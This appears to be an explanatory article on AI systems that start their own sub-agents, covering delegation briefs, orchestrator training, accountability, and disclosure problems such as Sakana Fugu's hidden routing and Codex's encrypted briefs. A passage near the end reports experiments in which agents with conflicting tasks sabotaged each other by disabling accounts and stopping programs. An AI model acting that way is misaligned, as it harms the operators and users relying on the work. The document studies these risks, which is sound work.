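# Oversight and accountability when AI systems create their own sub-agents

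## What it means for an AI system to create its own sub-agents

Some AI systems handle a large task by dividing it up and starting other AI systems to do the parts. The user writes one request and gets one answer, but anywhere from two to several hundred AI workers may have read files, searched the web, written text and sent messages to produce it, each following instructions that another AI model wrote moments earlier. By late 2026 this was an ordinary commercial feature. OpenAI offers software developers a setting, still in beta, that lets a model start and coordinate others. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a consumer product, runs up to 300 at once. Dividing the work lets the parts run at the same time, so they finish sooner, and each worker deals only with the material relevant to its part. But it also makes it harder to establish what the system did, on whose authority, and who has to put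 things right after a mistake.

### Agents, orchestrators and briefs

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop and can use tools and take actions as well as produce text. The model reads the task, calls a tool (a web search, a database query, a command that sends an e-mail), reads the result, and repeats this until the work is finished. Researchers have not settled on one definition. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied four working tests instead of choosing an existing definition. An agent had to do most of a task without continuous input from the user, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment as well as converse, and handle vague instructions on unfamiliar tasks. A sub-agent can have the same considerable latitude.

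The orchestrator is the agent that receives the user's task, divides it and hands parts to other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026), a paper on software for running agents, treats the orchestrator as an ordinary agent that has a favourable position in the flow of information and can call other agents the way it calls any other tool.

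Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, give a compact account of what creating a sub-agent involves. They write any agent as four parts:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

I is the instruction, including what counts as success. C is the context, the background material that the orchestrator selects. T is the set of tools, and M is the model that does the work. The orchestrator has only two moves. Delegate(Φ) fills in the four parts and starts a sub-agent. Finish(y) ends the run with the answer y. The sub-agent runs on model M, can use only the tools in T, and starts with only I and C as input. It returns a short summary, any files it has made, and error messages if it failed. The orchestrator reads these and makes its next move. I and C together are the brief that an orchestrator gives a sub-agent.

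### The letting agency

In a hypothetical case, a clerk at a letting agency, a firm that manages rented homes for landlords, asks an AI assistant to chase overdue rent but leave out tenants who dispute the bill. The assistant, acting as orchestrator, creates three sub-agents: a ledger reader to find the accounts in arrears, a letter writer to draft the demands, and a sender to send them. It writes a brief for each but leaves the exception for disputed bills out of all three. A tenant who is disputing the bill receives a demand with the wrong late fee.

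The two mistakes here may have separate causes. The missing sentence in the briefs explains why the demand went to somebody the clerk had excluded. The facts so far don't show why the fee was wrong. The ledger reader may have copied a figure wrongly, the letter writer may have miscalculated, or the agency's ledger may have contained an error from the start.

The clerk is the user, the person who gives the system its task. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work or offers it to its customers. The provider is the company that builds the agent system and puts it on the market. The model developer is the company that trained a model the system calls. The tenant is an affected third party, who gave the system no instructions and may not know it exists.

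The provider and the model developer are often different companies. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied rely on just three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Control over the letter to the tenant is therefore divided among several parties. The model developer shaped how the model interprets instructions, the provider built the orchestrator around it, the agency connected it to the ledger and the outgoing mail, and the clerk typed the request.

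In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith make a related distinction between a model's "principals" and third parties. Principals are those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Third parties are people whose interests it should weigh. In the example, the clerk is a principal and the tenant is a third party. The only explicit protection for the tenant's interest in the instructions was the clerk's exception, which the orchestrator dropped.

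### Who specifies the sub-agent

Some products let users configure sub-agents in advance, and some include sub-agents that the provider defines. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, does both. A user can write a short file that gives a sub-agent a name, a description of when to use it, standing instructions and, optionally, a model and a list of permitted tools. Claude Code also has built-in sub-agents such as Explore, which can search code but not edit it. The main agent starts Explore when a search seems useful.

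Run-time creation goes further, because the orchestrator decides during the task which sub-agents to start and writes their instructions, with no human having specified them. Moonshot AI advertises its product as having no predefined roles and an organisation "designed by AI, not humans". The user describes a task and can then watch the sub-agents appear. The letting agency's assistant works this way.

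| Arrangement | Who specifies the sub-agent | Who decides to start it | Who writes its brief for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-configured | The user | The user or the orchestrator | The orchestrator |
| Provider-defined | The provider | Usually the orchestrator | The orchestrator |
| Run-time creation | The orchestrator | The orchestrator | The orchestrator |

The last column is the same throughout, at least in products that work like Claude Code. Anthropic explains that a user can require a particular sub-agent by name, but the main agent still writes its prompt. Even if the agency's staff had set up a careful letter-writing sub-agent months earlier, the exception could still have been left out unless they had put it in the standing instructions.

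Under the other two arrangements, the user ordinarily has no say in which sub-agents exist. A programmer using Claude Code can replace or disable the built-in ones, but a clerk using a finished office product probably cannot. Run-time creation also removes the chance for anyone to examine the sub-agent beforehand. Anthropic can test Explore before releasing it, but no provider can test a letter writer created after the clerk has pressed "enter". The provider can test only the orchestrator's general tendency to write good or bad briefs.

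How much the orchestrator decides also varies. In Ruan and colleagues' system, it chooses all four parts, including the model. In OpenAI's version, the sub-agents share the model and tools of the original request, so the orchestrator only divides the work and writes the briefs. The argument for letting the orchestrator choose more is that a fixed set of roles cannot cover the variety of subtasks in open-ended work, and that designing each role by hand takes considerable effort.

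### Why a sub-agent is not a subroutine

Ordinary software also hands out work that users cannot see. A person who pays a bill online sets off thousands of subroutines, which are pieces of code that other code calls by name to do a fixed job, without choosing or seeing any of them. Few people would call that a problem of authority, so being hidden from users does not by itself make sub-agents a new problem.

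A subroutine and a sub-agent differ in what they do with the input they receive. A human programmer typically wrote the subroutine, and other people can read and test it before anyone relies on it. If the calling code leaves out a required value, the call normally fails with an error. A plain-language brief to a sub-agent has no such safeguard. For example, "Draft a demand for each account in arrears" is a complete and sensible instruction, so the sub-agent cannot tell from it that a condition is missing.

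In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw the boundary in much the same place. They reserve the word "delegation" for tasks too complex for a system subroutine, and note that an agent may also pass work to a specialist model with no notable agency of its own. In their account, delegation involves more than dividing up a task, because it also assigns authority and responsibility, and therefore accountability for the outcome. Good delegation also requires clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and a way to establish trust between the parties.

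The letting agency's orchestrator met only half of that standard. It passed on authority, since the sender could write to tenants in the agency's name. It is hard to see how it passed on responsibility, because a sub-agent cannot pay compensation or appear before a court. Tomašev and colleagues are describing what delegation ought to include, and they argue that existing multi-agent systems lack mechanisms for enforcing accountability. The law may be better served by treating a sub-agent as a tool of the system that started it, in which case responsibility never moved. That description still leaves open which person or company was responsible to begin with, and it does not solve the practical problem that the tool has discretion.

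A sub-agent's discretion depends on its brief. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish atomic execution, in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it may break up an objective and pursue sub-goals of its own. Even a narrow brief has gaps. Anthropic notes, in a discussion of trustworthy agents, that a model can fill some gaps by looking things up, but only the user can settle those that concern preference or intent. Stopping at every question would remove most of the autonomy that makes an agent useful, but an agent that never stops to ask may misread what the user wanted.

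A sub-agent is in a worse position to strike this balance than the agent the user is talking to. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent in Claude Code normally starts without seeing the user's conversation, and it has no tool for asking the user questions. The exception is a "fork", a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation. If a letter-writing sub-agent built like this were unsure whether a late fee applies, it would have to guess or report the doubt to the orchestrator.

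The same manual advises users to restate any rule that must reach a sub-agent. Some sub-agents, such as Explore, start without the user's standing instruction files, but the manual says most rules need not reach them because the main agent still has the rules when it reads the results. This seems right for a sub-agent that searches and reports. It would not have helped the tenant, because the sender acts on the world, and the demand has gone out by the time the orchestrator reads its report.

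Sub-agents may also delegate to further sub-agents. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of them below the main conversation, while OpenAI sets no fixed limit on depth. The people and agents through which a task and the authority for it pass form a delegation chain. In the example, the chain is short, running from clerk to orchestrator to sender. Each extra link requires another brief, which may leave out a condition. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in longer chains small mismatches of intent can spread quickly, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". They also warn that an "accountability vacuum" may arise, because nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit a sub-agent many steps away. Details can also be lost when results are passed back up the chain. *Linglong Agent Service* notes that sub-agents return compressed results, which give the orchestrator less material to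 process but may omit something important.

### What ran, who authorised it, and who answers for it

When the tenant complains, the agency has to find out which agents ran, on which models, with what briefs and tools, and who authorised them. Somebody also has to answer for the error by explaining it, correcting it and perhaps paying for it.

In many systems, somebody has approved the use of sub-agents in advance, but nobody approves each one. The clerk, for example, asked for rent to be chased but never approved a sender. OpenAI suggests instructions that a developer can give the orchestrator, either to start sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks for them or to start them proactively whenever they would materially improve speed or quality. The developer's choice then applies to every user of the product. Anthropic documents an "orchestration mode" with standing consent, in which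 the model works alone only on conversational or trivial turns.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, begin from a similar incident. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an e-mail and sends it, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed something it should not have. They use the case to separate three terms that people often run together:

- Accountability is the aim. Someone who examines the system afterwards can establish whether it kept to the rules and, if it broke them, who or what was responsible.
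- Auditability is a property of the system. It leaves enough trustworthy evidence to make that determination possible.
- Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from the evidence, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

At the letting agency, a reliable record that preserved the three briefs would make the system more auditable. A manager who read the record and noticed the missing exception would be auditing it. Accountability would require the manager to establish that the demand broke the clerk's instruction and to name a party who must put it right.

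Nian and colleagues argue that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability", and they set out five conditions for it. They expect it to fail in delegation, among other places. In their example, agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A initiated the task or that the system selected the add-on during the run. At the letting agency, such a log would point to the sender, which may have done exactly what its brief asked.

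The thesis is convincing for compliance, since nobody can check a system's conduct against a rule without evidence of the conduct. It is less clearly true of responsibility. A law that made the agency liable for whatever its assistant sends would give the tenant someone to claim against, with or without a log. Even a good log may not settle who is liable. An audit of this sort identifies a responsible component or a chain of them, and a component cannot compensate a tenant. The agency could prove that the orchestrator dropped the exception and still have to argue with the provider and the model developer over which of them is liable for the orchestrator.

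## How sub-agents are created and assigned work

The clerk's exception for disputed bills could have been lost at several points between the request and the letters. An orchestrator first decides whether to delegate. If it does, it writes a brief, picks the background material, tools and model, and starts the sub-agent. It then reads a short report from the sub-agent, works the result into its answer, and decides whether to delegate again.

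### One cycle of delegation

Ruan and colleagues published the prompts for AOrchestra, the system that describes every agent by its instruction, context, tools and model. The orchestrator's prompt contains the user's question, the history of earlier subtasks, a table of model prices and how many of the ten allowed attempts remain. In each cycle, the orchestrator first judges whether the results so far answer the question, then either submits the answer or delegates only the remaining work. In many other systems, the orchestrator can also use ordinary tools, so it has to decide whether to create a sub-agent or do the work itself.

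To delegate, the orchestrator writes a short structured message with its reasoning and the four parts of the specification. According to the prompt, the instruction should be specific, such as extracting the second word of a named paper's abstract, and the orchestrator should choose cheap models for simple work and stronger ones for complex reasoning. The software then starts the sub-agent, which has up to 50 steps. In tests on command-line tasks, every sub-agent starts in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computer. Anything the previous sub-agent installed is gone, and the new one will reinstall it only if the brief lists the steps.

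When the sub-agent stops, a separate model call condenses the record of its work into five to ten bullet points on what is complete and what remains.

Merging the results is easy when the answer is a single number, as it often is in Ruan and colleagues' tests, but takes more work when the answer is a long report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that combines the findings of several search sub-agents, decides whether to create more, and then passes everything to a separate agent that matches claims to their sources.

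In AOrchestra's formal definition, a sub-agent receives only its instruction and context. In two of the three sets of tests, though, its prompt also includes the user's original question, "for reference". At the letting agency, a letter writer built this way would have received the clerk's exception even if the orchestrator had not passed it on. This safeguard seems easy to add, but it gives the sub-agent more to read, and the sub-agent may go beyond its own part of the job or see confidential details it doesn't need.

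### A specification for the letter writer

The table shows two versions of the letter writer in AOrchestra's terms. Both would look reasonable to someone who hadn't read the clerk's message.

| Part | Version that loses the exception | Version that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction (I) | Draft a demand for each account in arrears. | Draft one demand for each account in arrears, except where the tenant disputes the bill. List the accounts you skip. The task is complete when every account has a draft or an entry on that list. |
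| Context (C) | Names, addresses and amounts owed | Names, addresses, amounts owed, due dates and dispute status; the agency's late-fee rule; the clerk's request in full |
| Tools (T) | Read the letter template; save a draft | Read the letter template; save a draft |
| Model (M) | A cheap model | A cheap model |

Adding the missing sentence to the instruction would not be enough, because the letter writer can apply the exception only if it has a list of tenants who dispute their bills, and that information has to come from the ledger reader. The orchestrator therefore has to account for the exception in the first brief, before it assigns any letters. The late fee raises a similar problem, since a letter writer without the agency's rule in its context would have to get the fee from somewhere else.

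Sub-agents can do better with selected context than with the orchestrator's whole history. Ruan and colleagues tested this on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require searching, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They kept the sub-agent's model and tools the same and changed only its context. They report 86% correct with the instruction alone, 84% with the orchestrator's whole history, and 96% with material that the orchestrator had selected. They think the instruction alone leaves out clues from earlier steps, while the full history includes too much irrelevant text.

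That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper's separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions work out at 84%, 84% and 92% overall, not 86%, 84% and 96%. On either set of figures, selection added only four to six correct answers out of 50. The questions also have a single correct answer, so the test is little help in understanding conditions such as the clerk's, where a well-written letter can still go to the wrong person.

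### How an orchestrator learns to delegate

The simplest method is to write delegation rules into the orchestrator's prompt. Anthropic's engineers did this for their research system after early versions misjudged how much effort a question needed. Their rules prescribe one agent and three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four sub-agents for a direct comparison, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research. The research group Epoch AI predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that prompt-based set-ups would not last, and several developers have since trained models specifically to orchestrate.

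Ruan and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a stronger orchestrator. Before training, a system with Qwen3-8B as the orchestrator and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, for the sub-agents answered 57.0% of GAIA questions correctly. Training Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 recorded decisions and runs by a stronger orchestrator raised the score to 68.5%. The average cost per question also rose, from $0.36 to $0.68, and the trained orchestrator made 56% more attempts, so some of what it learned may have been to keep trying. In another experiment, they had a model repeatedly revise the orchestrator's written instructions based on both results and costs. This produced a smaller gain, from 72.1% to 75.2%, but cut the cost from $0.70 to $0.57.

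#### Kimi's agent swarm

Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is trained towards those that score well. *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* traces the idea to a Moonshot AI employee who wanted a daily summary of stock-market information. After writing a hundred lines of if-then rules, the employee realised they amounted to a hand-coded multi-agent system, and the team asked whether a model could design one itself.

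*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a method called parallel-agent reinforcement learning, which trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are fixed copies of an earlier stage of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports like search engine results. The team says it froze the sub-agents because training all the agents together is unstable and because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for the outcome, since the final answer can be correct despite a sub-agent's faulty work or wrong despite its good work.

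For a task x and a solution y, the orchestrator's reward is:

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The last term, r_perf, measures how good the solution is. The other two correct failures that appear during training. An orchestrator may learn to do all the work alone, which the team call "serial collapse", so r_parallel rewards it for creating sub-agents. It can then exploit that reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only r_perf.

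The team also limit how long a run may take, using a measure called critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

At each stage t, the critical-step count adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the letting agency keeps a ledger for each of three branches. The orchestrator takes one step to start three ledger readers, which need 12, 8 and 5 steps. The stage takes 13 critical steps, although the agents take 26 steps in all. Splitting the 12-step job evenly would reduce the critical steps to 9, while splitting the five-step job would not reduce them at all.

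According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement, the system could run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps at its release in January 2026, and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Moonshot AI raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and more than 4,000 tool calls with Kimi K2.6 in April, and later moved the product to a newer model, Kimi K3. The speed claim comes from broad searches on the WideSearch benchmark, where the Kimi Team measured speedups of 3 to 4.5 times, with larger speedups on more demanding targets.

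Nothing in the reward directly measures whether a brief preserved the user's conditions. A letter writer that drafted demands to every tenant in arrears would count as having finished its subtask. Only r_perf could penalise the lost exception, and only if the designers of the scoring had included a check for it. Moonshot AI also says that training only the orchestrator provides "clear accountability". This is true in a narrow sense, because any improvement during training must come from the orchestrator, but it does not identify which agent is at fault when a customer's task goes wrong.

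#### The Conductor and TRINITY

Kimi's orchestrator directs copies of its own model family. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese company Sakana AI instead trained a small model, with seven billion parameters, to direct larger models from several companies. The larger models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models.

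The Conductor reads a question and writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step it names a worker, writes that worker's subtask in ordinary language, and lists which earlier answers the worker may see. In one example, the plan tells one model to devise an algorithm and a second model, which can see the first model's answer, to turn it into a program. The subtask determines the worker's role, such as planner or checker.

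Training used 960 problems with known answers and 200 rounds of reinforcement learning. The Conductor received 0 for a plan that the software could not read, 0.5 for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer, and 1 for one that led to a correct answer. Without being shown how to divide the problems, it learned to use about two workers on multiple-choice knowledge questions and three or four on hard programming problems, and it averaged three steps overall.

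The Conductor averaged 77.3% across seven benchmarks, while GPT-5, the best single worker, averaged 74.8%. The margin was wider on three benchmarks outside the training set, where a comparison under tighter limits gave the Conductor 61.9% and the best worker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52.3%. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version with three billion parameters. It learned to choose the same workers as the larger Conductor but scored lower, which they attribute to its weaker instructions. This is evidence that the instructions matter separately from the choice of model.

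The basic Conductor writes its whole plan before the first worker starts, so it cannot fix a poor instruction based on a worker's result. A later version can call itself again with its earlier plan and the latest answer. This change raised the average score across three benchmarks only slightly, to 63.0%.

In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and Nielsen (2025) trained an even more limited coordinator, which selects among models and gives each of them one of three set roles. They used an evolutionary strategy, which tries many slightly different versions of the coordinator and moves towards those that score best. TRINITY can devise a plan that involves tools but cannot carry it out, so it is further from a working office assistant than Kimi's swarm. Still, both Sakana systems let the coordinator, rather than the user, make the important choice of which company's model will answer a question.

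### Who triggers the creation

Products differ in how much the user must do before a sub-agent starts. According to OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation, its programming agent, Codex, starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks for them. One reason for this restraint is cost, since each sub-agent makes its own model and tool calls. The rule may already have been loosening, as Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* that a June release added further delegation modes to what had been an all-or-nothing policy. In OpenAI's programming interface, the developer sets this policy instead.

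| Product | Who triggers a sub-agent | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, as documented in mid-2026 | The user | Asks for sub-agents |
| OpenAI's programming interface | The orchestrator, within the developer's instructions | Depends on the developer |
| Claude Code | The main agent or the user | Nothing, or names a sub-agent |
| Anthropic's Research feature | The lead agent | Submits a question |
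| Kimi's Agent Swarm | The orchestrator | Selects the swarm and describes a task |

Sub-agents are now common in programming tools. Willison (2026) lists seven tools that support them, including Codex, Claude Code, and products from Google, Mistral and Microsoft. Willison also reproduces a request from the Codex documentation in which the user names three sub-agents and assigns one to reproduce a fault, another to trace the code responsible, and the third to make the smallest repair. A user who writes this request has approved both the use of sub-agents and the division of work among them, while a user who selects Kimi's swarm has approved only their use.

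### Where the user's intent gets lost

Anthropic's engineers found that vague briefs caused problems in their research system. At first the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The engineers concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The clerk's exception would belong under boundaries, but the orchestrator still has to recognise it as a boundary.

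A brief can also contain too much. Ruan and colleagues describe a system answering a question about a set of Chinese zodiac figures in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. In its first brief, the orchestrator suggested wrong catalogue numbers from memory. The sub-agent found that they belonged to unrelated works, and in the next brief the orchestrator told a new sub-agent to avoid them. The system reached the right answer after ten attempts, at a cost of about $3. It recovered because the sub-agent could check the guess against the museum's catalogue. If an orchestrator guessed a late fee and put it in the brief, the letter writer might have nothing to check it against.

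The orchestrator can lose the instruction before it writes any brief. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off its working text beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A condition that the plan omits may then be lost permanently. In the version Anthropic described, the lead agent also had to wait for each group of sub-agents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked. If it recalled the exception midway, it could apply it only in the next round.

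More information can be lost when a sub-agent reports back. The Kimi Team treat short reports as an advantage because they keep clutter out of the orchestrator's working text. But a sub-agent judges what is relevant by its brief. If it was told to find amounts owed in a ledger, it might see the note "tenant disputes this charge" and leave it out of its report because the brief didn't mention disputes.

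Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments that suggest how much dividing information among agents can harm a decision. Four agents discussed a choice and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. These agents were equals in a discussion, so the percentages may not apply to an orchestrator that collects reports, but an orchestrator has the same problem if nobody reports the decisive fact.

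### When sub-agents help and when they hurt

Sub-agents work best on broad searches that divide into independent parts. On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent using Claude Opus 4 with sub-agents using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index. The single agent searched slowly, one item at a time, and failed.

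Much of that advantage may come simply from doing more work. Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that, for the same task, multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent, because the agents duplicate background material, exchange messages and summarise results for each other. A fair test would give a single agent the same token budget, but the 90.2% figure does not come from such a test.

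Most of Kimi K2.5's gain from using a swarm on BrowseComp was available without sub-agents. K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% as a swarm, but a single agent that discarded old material when its context window filled up scored 74.9%. (Moonshot AI's product page lists different BrowseComp figures, 15.9% and 33.3%, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.) The swarm also improved from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch and from 41.6% to 58.3% on the company's own test, which includes very large jobs designed to suit a swarm. The swarm's speed advantage is easier to accept, since independent searches finish sooner when they run in parallel.

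AOrchestra shows that delegation can be good value as well as expensive. Using Gemini 3 Flash throughout, it answered 80.0% of GAIA questions at an average of $0.79 each, while a simple single agent on the same model answered 49.1% at $0.07. With sub-agents on the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.2, it answered 67.9% at $0.14, making it more accurate and cheaper than a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, which answered 53.9% at $0.19. On a set of software repairs, however, a minimal single agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 84% of the tasks, while AOrchestra with DeepSeek sub-agents solved 76%.

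Software is difficult to divide because one change can break another. OpenAI's *Subagents* advises programmers to use parallel agents first for reading, testing and summarising, and to be more careful when several agents will edit code at once. In the August 2026 experiments, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game. The share of proposed changes that reached the finished program fell as groups grew, steeply for the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared work and had a high rate of accepted changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were poor.

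Agents with conflicting instructions can sabotage each other as well as waste effort. Anthropic had three agents rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling any of them about the others. With every model tested, agents began to sabotage each other's work, for instance by disabling the other agents' accounts or repeatedly stopping their programs. The agents eventually reached a truce in 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or didn't end. No orchestrator wrote these tasks, but one could create the same situation by giving two sub-agents overlapping instructions.

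Finally, some sub-agents are unnecessary. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started as many as 50 for simple questions, so the engineers added rules on effort. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work and seeing where it struggles. By that standard, the rent task was a poor candidate for three sub-agents. The letters depend on the ledger and sending depends on the letters, so little of the work can happen at the same time, and each hand-over is another chance to lose the exception. A single agent would have had the clerk's message available throughout. A better argument than speed for a separate sender is that the agency could allow only that agent to write to tenants.

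## What users are told about the models and agents that ran

When the letting agency's assistant finishes the rent task, the clerk may see only one line, such as "14 demands sent". Whether the clerk can find out more depends on what the provider discloses. It could disclose four separate things:

- that sub-agents ran, and how many
- which models they used, and therefore which companies' systems handled the tenants' details
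- what briefs the orchestrator gave them
- what they did, such as the files they read, the tools they called and the letters they sent

A product can disclose some information about the models and agents that ran and hide the rest. In June 2026, Sakana AI launched a product that doesn't reveal which models worked on a request or how it divided the work. In the same month, OpenAI changed Codex so that developers could still see what sub-agents did but could no longer read some of the instructions given to them.

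### A team of models sold as one

Sakana Fugu is a language model that either answers a request alone or assembles a team from a pool of other models, sometimes including copies of itself. It grew out of the Conductor and TRINITY, Sakana AI's research on training one model to direct others. A developer sends a request to a single address and gets back a single answer, as with an ordinary model. Sakana AI treats this as a selling point in its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, because "the complexity of a multi-agent system never reaches your code".

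By December 2026, Sakana AI's product page also gave a commercial reason. The company regards the choice of models and the way Fugu coordinates them as proprietary, so "this routing information is not exposed by design". A customer knows that Fugu can use a team of models, but not which ones worked on a given request or how they divided it. A developer using OpenAI's programming interface does know which model ran, because sub-agents there use the same model as the original request. Some of the agents' work in Fugu may still be visible. Sakana AI supplies an installer for using Fugu inside Codex or Claude Code, where a developer should at least see changes to local files, though not which model proposed them.

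In the basic version of Fugu, customers can exclude particular models or providers from the pool to meet their own rules on data, privacy or compliance. They cannot do this in Fugu Max or in Fugu Ultra, the version for the hardest problems. Sakana AI says that Ultra needs its full pool to perform well and that Max has to balance cost against performance. Enterprise customers who need a particular set of models can ask for a customised service.

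Excluding a model takes effect before any data is sent, so it would help the letting agency if it must not send tenants' details to a certain company. A list of models provided after the run would come too late. But the agency could not see which models ran, so it would have to trust Sakana AI that the exclusion worked. It also could not tell, after a bad answer, which model to exclude next time.

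Sakana AI reveals some facts about the pools. For example, Fugu Max includes NVIDIA's Nemotron models, while Fugu Ultra's pool does not include GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1. The company expects to update Fugu about two weeks after a new frontier model becomes public, so even a complete list would soon be out of date.

Customers may also sometimes be able to guess which model ran by comparing their bill with published prices. Sakana AI reports the cost of each request. Until 5 January 2027, pay-as-you-go customers of basic Fugu pay the underlying model's normal rate when only one agent is active, and the rate of the most expensive tier involved when several are. Elsewhere on the same page, however, Sakana AI ties the rate to the customer's whole pool, in which case the bill would reveal much less. From January the company will charge a fixed rate regardless of which models or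 how many agents run, so the bill will no longer help identify the model.

At launch, Sakana AI promised to give users more control over how Fugu works for them. By December it had added Fugu Max and a cybersecurity version, but it still kept the routing secret. That secrecy also affects people who are not its customers. If the provider had built the letting agency's assistant on Fugu Ultra, it could not have told the agency which models had read the ledger, and the agency could not have told the tenant.

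### Encrypted briefs in Codex

Codex consists of an open-source program that runs on the developer's machine and models that run on OpenAI's servers. Until June 2026, the program's local log contained each brief from the main agent to a sub-agent in plain text. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) gives an example in which the main agent tells a sub-agent to "review the authentication changes and report regressions". After OpenAI merged a change on 5 June, the log field that had held the brief contained only unreadable ciphertext.

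The main agent writes the brief on OpenAI's servers, where the company's programming interface now encrypts it and sends the ciphertext to the developer's machine. Codex stores the ciphertext but cannot read it. To start the sub-agent, Codex sends the same ciphertext back, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it and give the sub-agent the readable text. OpenAI can therefore read the brief, but the developer cannot. Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* that this is not end-to-end encryption in the usual sense.

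The change covered the first brief and any later messages to the sub-agent. Developers could still read a sub-agent's short task name and see when it started, which tools it called, which commands it ran, what output and code changes it produced, and what it finally reported.

#### Which models the change affected

Encryption applies only to the newer of Codex's two systems for running sub-agents. It first shipped on 8 June. From 14 July, according to Vaughan (2026), the list of models supplied with Codex required the newer system for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two larger models in that family. Turning the newer system off in the settings had no effect. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model, stayed on the older system with readable briefs. GPT-5.5 also forced encryption for a while, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI had apparently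 switched it back. Developers therefore could not read the briefs of the models they would most likely choose for complicated delegated work.

Encryption also caused faults. Several developers reported that hand-overs failed because the system could not decrypt the brief, sometimes even when the main agent and the sub-agent used the same model.

#### Issue 28058 and OpenAI's reply

On 13 June, Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, filed issue 28058 on GitHub, the site where OpenAI publishes the Codex code. In *Regression*, Remizov (2026) objected that the change had removed a readable record of the tasks given to sub-agents. He asked OpenAI to keep a second, readable copy of each brief in the developer's local history, without asking it to give up encryption.

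OpenAI's only known reply came in an InfoWorld report, cited by Vaughan, in which the company said the system "remains under development". OpenAI's June manual for Codex used the label "under development" for features that are not ready for use. That is hard to reconcile with making the system compulsory for its two larger models a month later. On 27 July the issue was still open and OpenAI had not officially responded. The company may have changed Codex since then.

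Vaughan contrasts this with Claude Code, where developers can inspect each hand-over on their own machines. One setting prints the sub-agent's role and the part of the task it received, and the message history keeps decisions, tool calls and results in order. These details are less certain than the facts about Codex because Vaughan takes them from another company's guide, not from Anthropic. Codex running Luna is a firmer comparison, since the same developer doing the same job could open the log and read every brief.

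### What the AI Agent Index found

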